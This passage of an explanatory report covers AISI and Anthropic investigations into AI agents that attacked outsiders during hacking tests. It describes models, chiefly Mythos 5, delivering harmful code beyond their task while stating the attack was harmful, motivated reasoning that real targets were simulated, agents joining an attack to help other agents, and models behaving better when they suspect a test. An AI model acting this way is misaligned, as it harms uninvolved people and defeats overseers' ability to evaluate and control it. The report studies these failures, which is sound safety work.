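Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reported AISI's follow-up experiments in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises that each gave the model a chance to attack outsiders, to find out whether the incident was a one-off. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise. When a model stopped short of doing so, they used its reasoning text to work out why.

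| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
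| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column nearly answers the question about weaker models. GPT-5.5 never delivered harmful code, mainly because something blocked it or it expected to be blocked. Opus 4.8 stopped for similar reasons. Both were somewhat inclined to attack but lacked the means, as competence amplification would predict of a weaker model. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why Mythos 5 attacked more often than the weaker Opus 4.8, and why OpenAI's two newer models attacked more often than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's rate of zero was, on its own, a poor guide to how its successors would behave.

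The comparison has two limitations. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so it might have attacked more often with more room. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results it received were fabricated, so it might behave differently with real targets.

Capability also can't explain how the later Claude models behaved. Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Mythos 5, yet it almost never delivered harmful code. Its stated reason was usually that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

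### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

The better-judgment view assumes that a model that can foresee harm will tend to avoid it. AISI's researchers tested this more directly than anyone had before, by replaying the real incident from the point just before Mythos 5 submitted its harmful code.

An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary, so the researchers could change what the model knew by editing that summary. They inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the internet was real. In some trials the model continued the task while software imitated the internet. In others the researchers asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

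With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the task, but it kept attacking. With all 16 additions, it attacked in all 25 trials. The researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. They were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Claude models Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Opus 5.5 did not attack. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

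Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model concluded that the test's designers had planted it as bait, although many real programmers keep such files. It sometimes cited dates in 2026 as a sign that the world around it was fake, although Anthropic had released it in June 2026. It also argued, circularly, that the exercise must have a solution and that attacking the maintainer was the only one left, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise.

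Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, and every one supported the conclusion that let the model continue. Mythos 5 gave more of these reasons than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability can't explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to finish the task.

Anthropic found the same bias in its own Mythos 5 incident. It showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the transcript separately, and they classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognized only about 1% as real.

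A more charitable explanation is that Mythos 5 forgot about the harm while focused on a long task, until a direct question reminded it. Anthropic's experiments with reminders give this some support. The model stopped at once in 90% of trials when a message restating the task's limits was the last thing it had read, but it stopped in only 40% when the message came three turns earlier.

But inattention can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real just before the model committed to publishing the package. The model then considered in its reasoning that the target might be real in about 88% of trials, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of trials. It abandoned that route in every trial only when told outright that the system was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those trials it looked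 for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

METR found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face also recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined it because they thought it would help the other agents.

These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the better-judgment view. Mythos 5 could tell that it would harm someone, but this did little to restrain it. In other models, judgment did affect conduct. Opus 4.7 knew that the company it attacked was real but assumed that it had permission. In replays of that incident, it took some action against the company's site in about 69% of trials. A notice on the site prohibiting access reduced this to 23%, and the remaining actions were mostly harmless reading of pages. An explicit instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

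Some of the models would also have quit if they could. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. When Anthropic gave the internal research model a working way to quit without penalty, the model quit in every trial soon after losing its target. *ImpossibleBench* similarly found that OpenAI's models cheat far less when they have an accepted way to give up. Some of the harm in these incidents therefore came from tests that gave the models no honest way to quit.

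### Why newer Claude models attacked less

Better training is the obvious explanation for the drop after Mythos 5, and Anthropic has some direct evidence for it. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5 during development and trained one of them on deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It released the other version, partly because staff found it more usable, and now calls that choice a mistake. In a later experiment, Anthropic gave a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, this copy averaged about 2.8, versus about 4.1 for the released model.

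Newer models may instead misbehave less because they recognize the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its alignment was being tested in only 2% of AISI's simulated exercises, while the more recent Claude models did so much more often. For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the drop in misbehavior to better alignment. System cards had already reported a rise in test awareness, but here it coincides with the improvement that might support the better-judgment view.

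Suspecting that someone is examining its conduct and thinking that its targets are fake probably have opposite effects on a model, since the first gives it a reason to behave well and the second may make it more willing to attack. In Anthropic's simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they had stated that the environment was simulated. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5, and when they did reach it, they took such actions less often. Their lower rate of harmful actions after reaching it suggests that restraint improved, though a model that also suspected an alignment test might behave in the same way.

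The size of the improvement is uncertain too. In Anthropic's version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. But four older models, from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, had rates between 21% and 39%. Mythos 5 therefore looks like an outlier on this test, and the newer models only returned to the earlier level. Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.1 is also about a hundred times AISI's. Anthropic counted more kinds of action as harmful, such as faking an identity, and the AI that ran its simulations tried to provoke misbehavior.

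Training and test awareness could both have contributed. Anthropic could help separate their effects by repeating AISI's exercises while weakening the internal patterns linked to test awareness, as it did with an early version of Mythos Preview. If Mythos 5.1 still refused to attack, better training would be the more likely explanation.

### How representative the incidents are

These cases consist of only one large break-in, ten of AISI's runs and seven of Anthropic's. All took place in tests where a model was told to hack something, often with no permitted way to succeed. AISI says it has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the filters on its public models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth.

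The behavior also occurs outside hacking exercises. Anthropic simulated ordinary software and data work that a model could finish only by testing or crossing the limits of its environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross them in 59% of runs and the older, weaker Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, while Mythos 5.1 never did. Training seems to explain these results better than capability does.

The failures to detect the incidents are weaker evidence of the models' skill than they seem, because a clumsy attacker could also have gone unnoticed in those conditions. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that the incidents had different causes, but in each case nobody was monitoring the tests as they ran (Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*). AISI's agents were active for three days, and Anthropic overlooked the January incident for about seven months.

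Dramatic incidents are also a biased sample. Developers and evaluators give their strongest models the hardest tests, the longest running times and the most freedom, so those models would cause the most striking incidents even if weaker ones were equally inclined to misbehave and equally effective. The sample is biased in the other direction too, because investigators learned of the Hugging Face and AISI cases when the agents set off security alarms, and misbehavior subtle enough to avoid those alarms would not be in the record.
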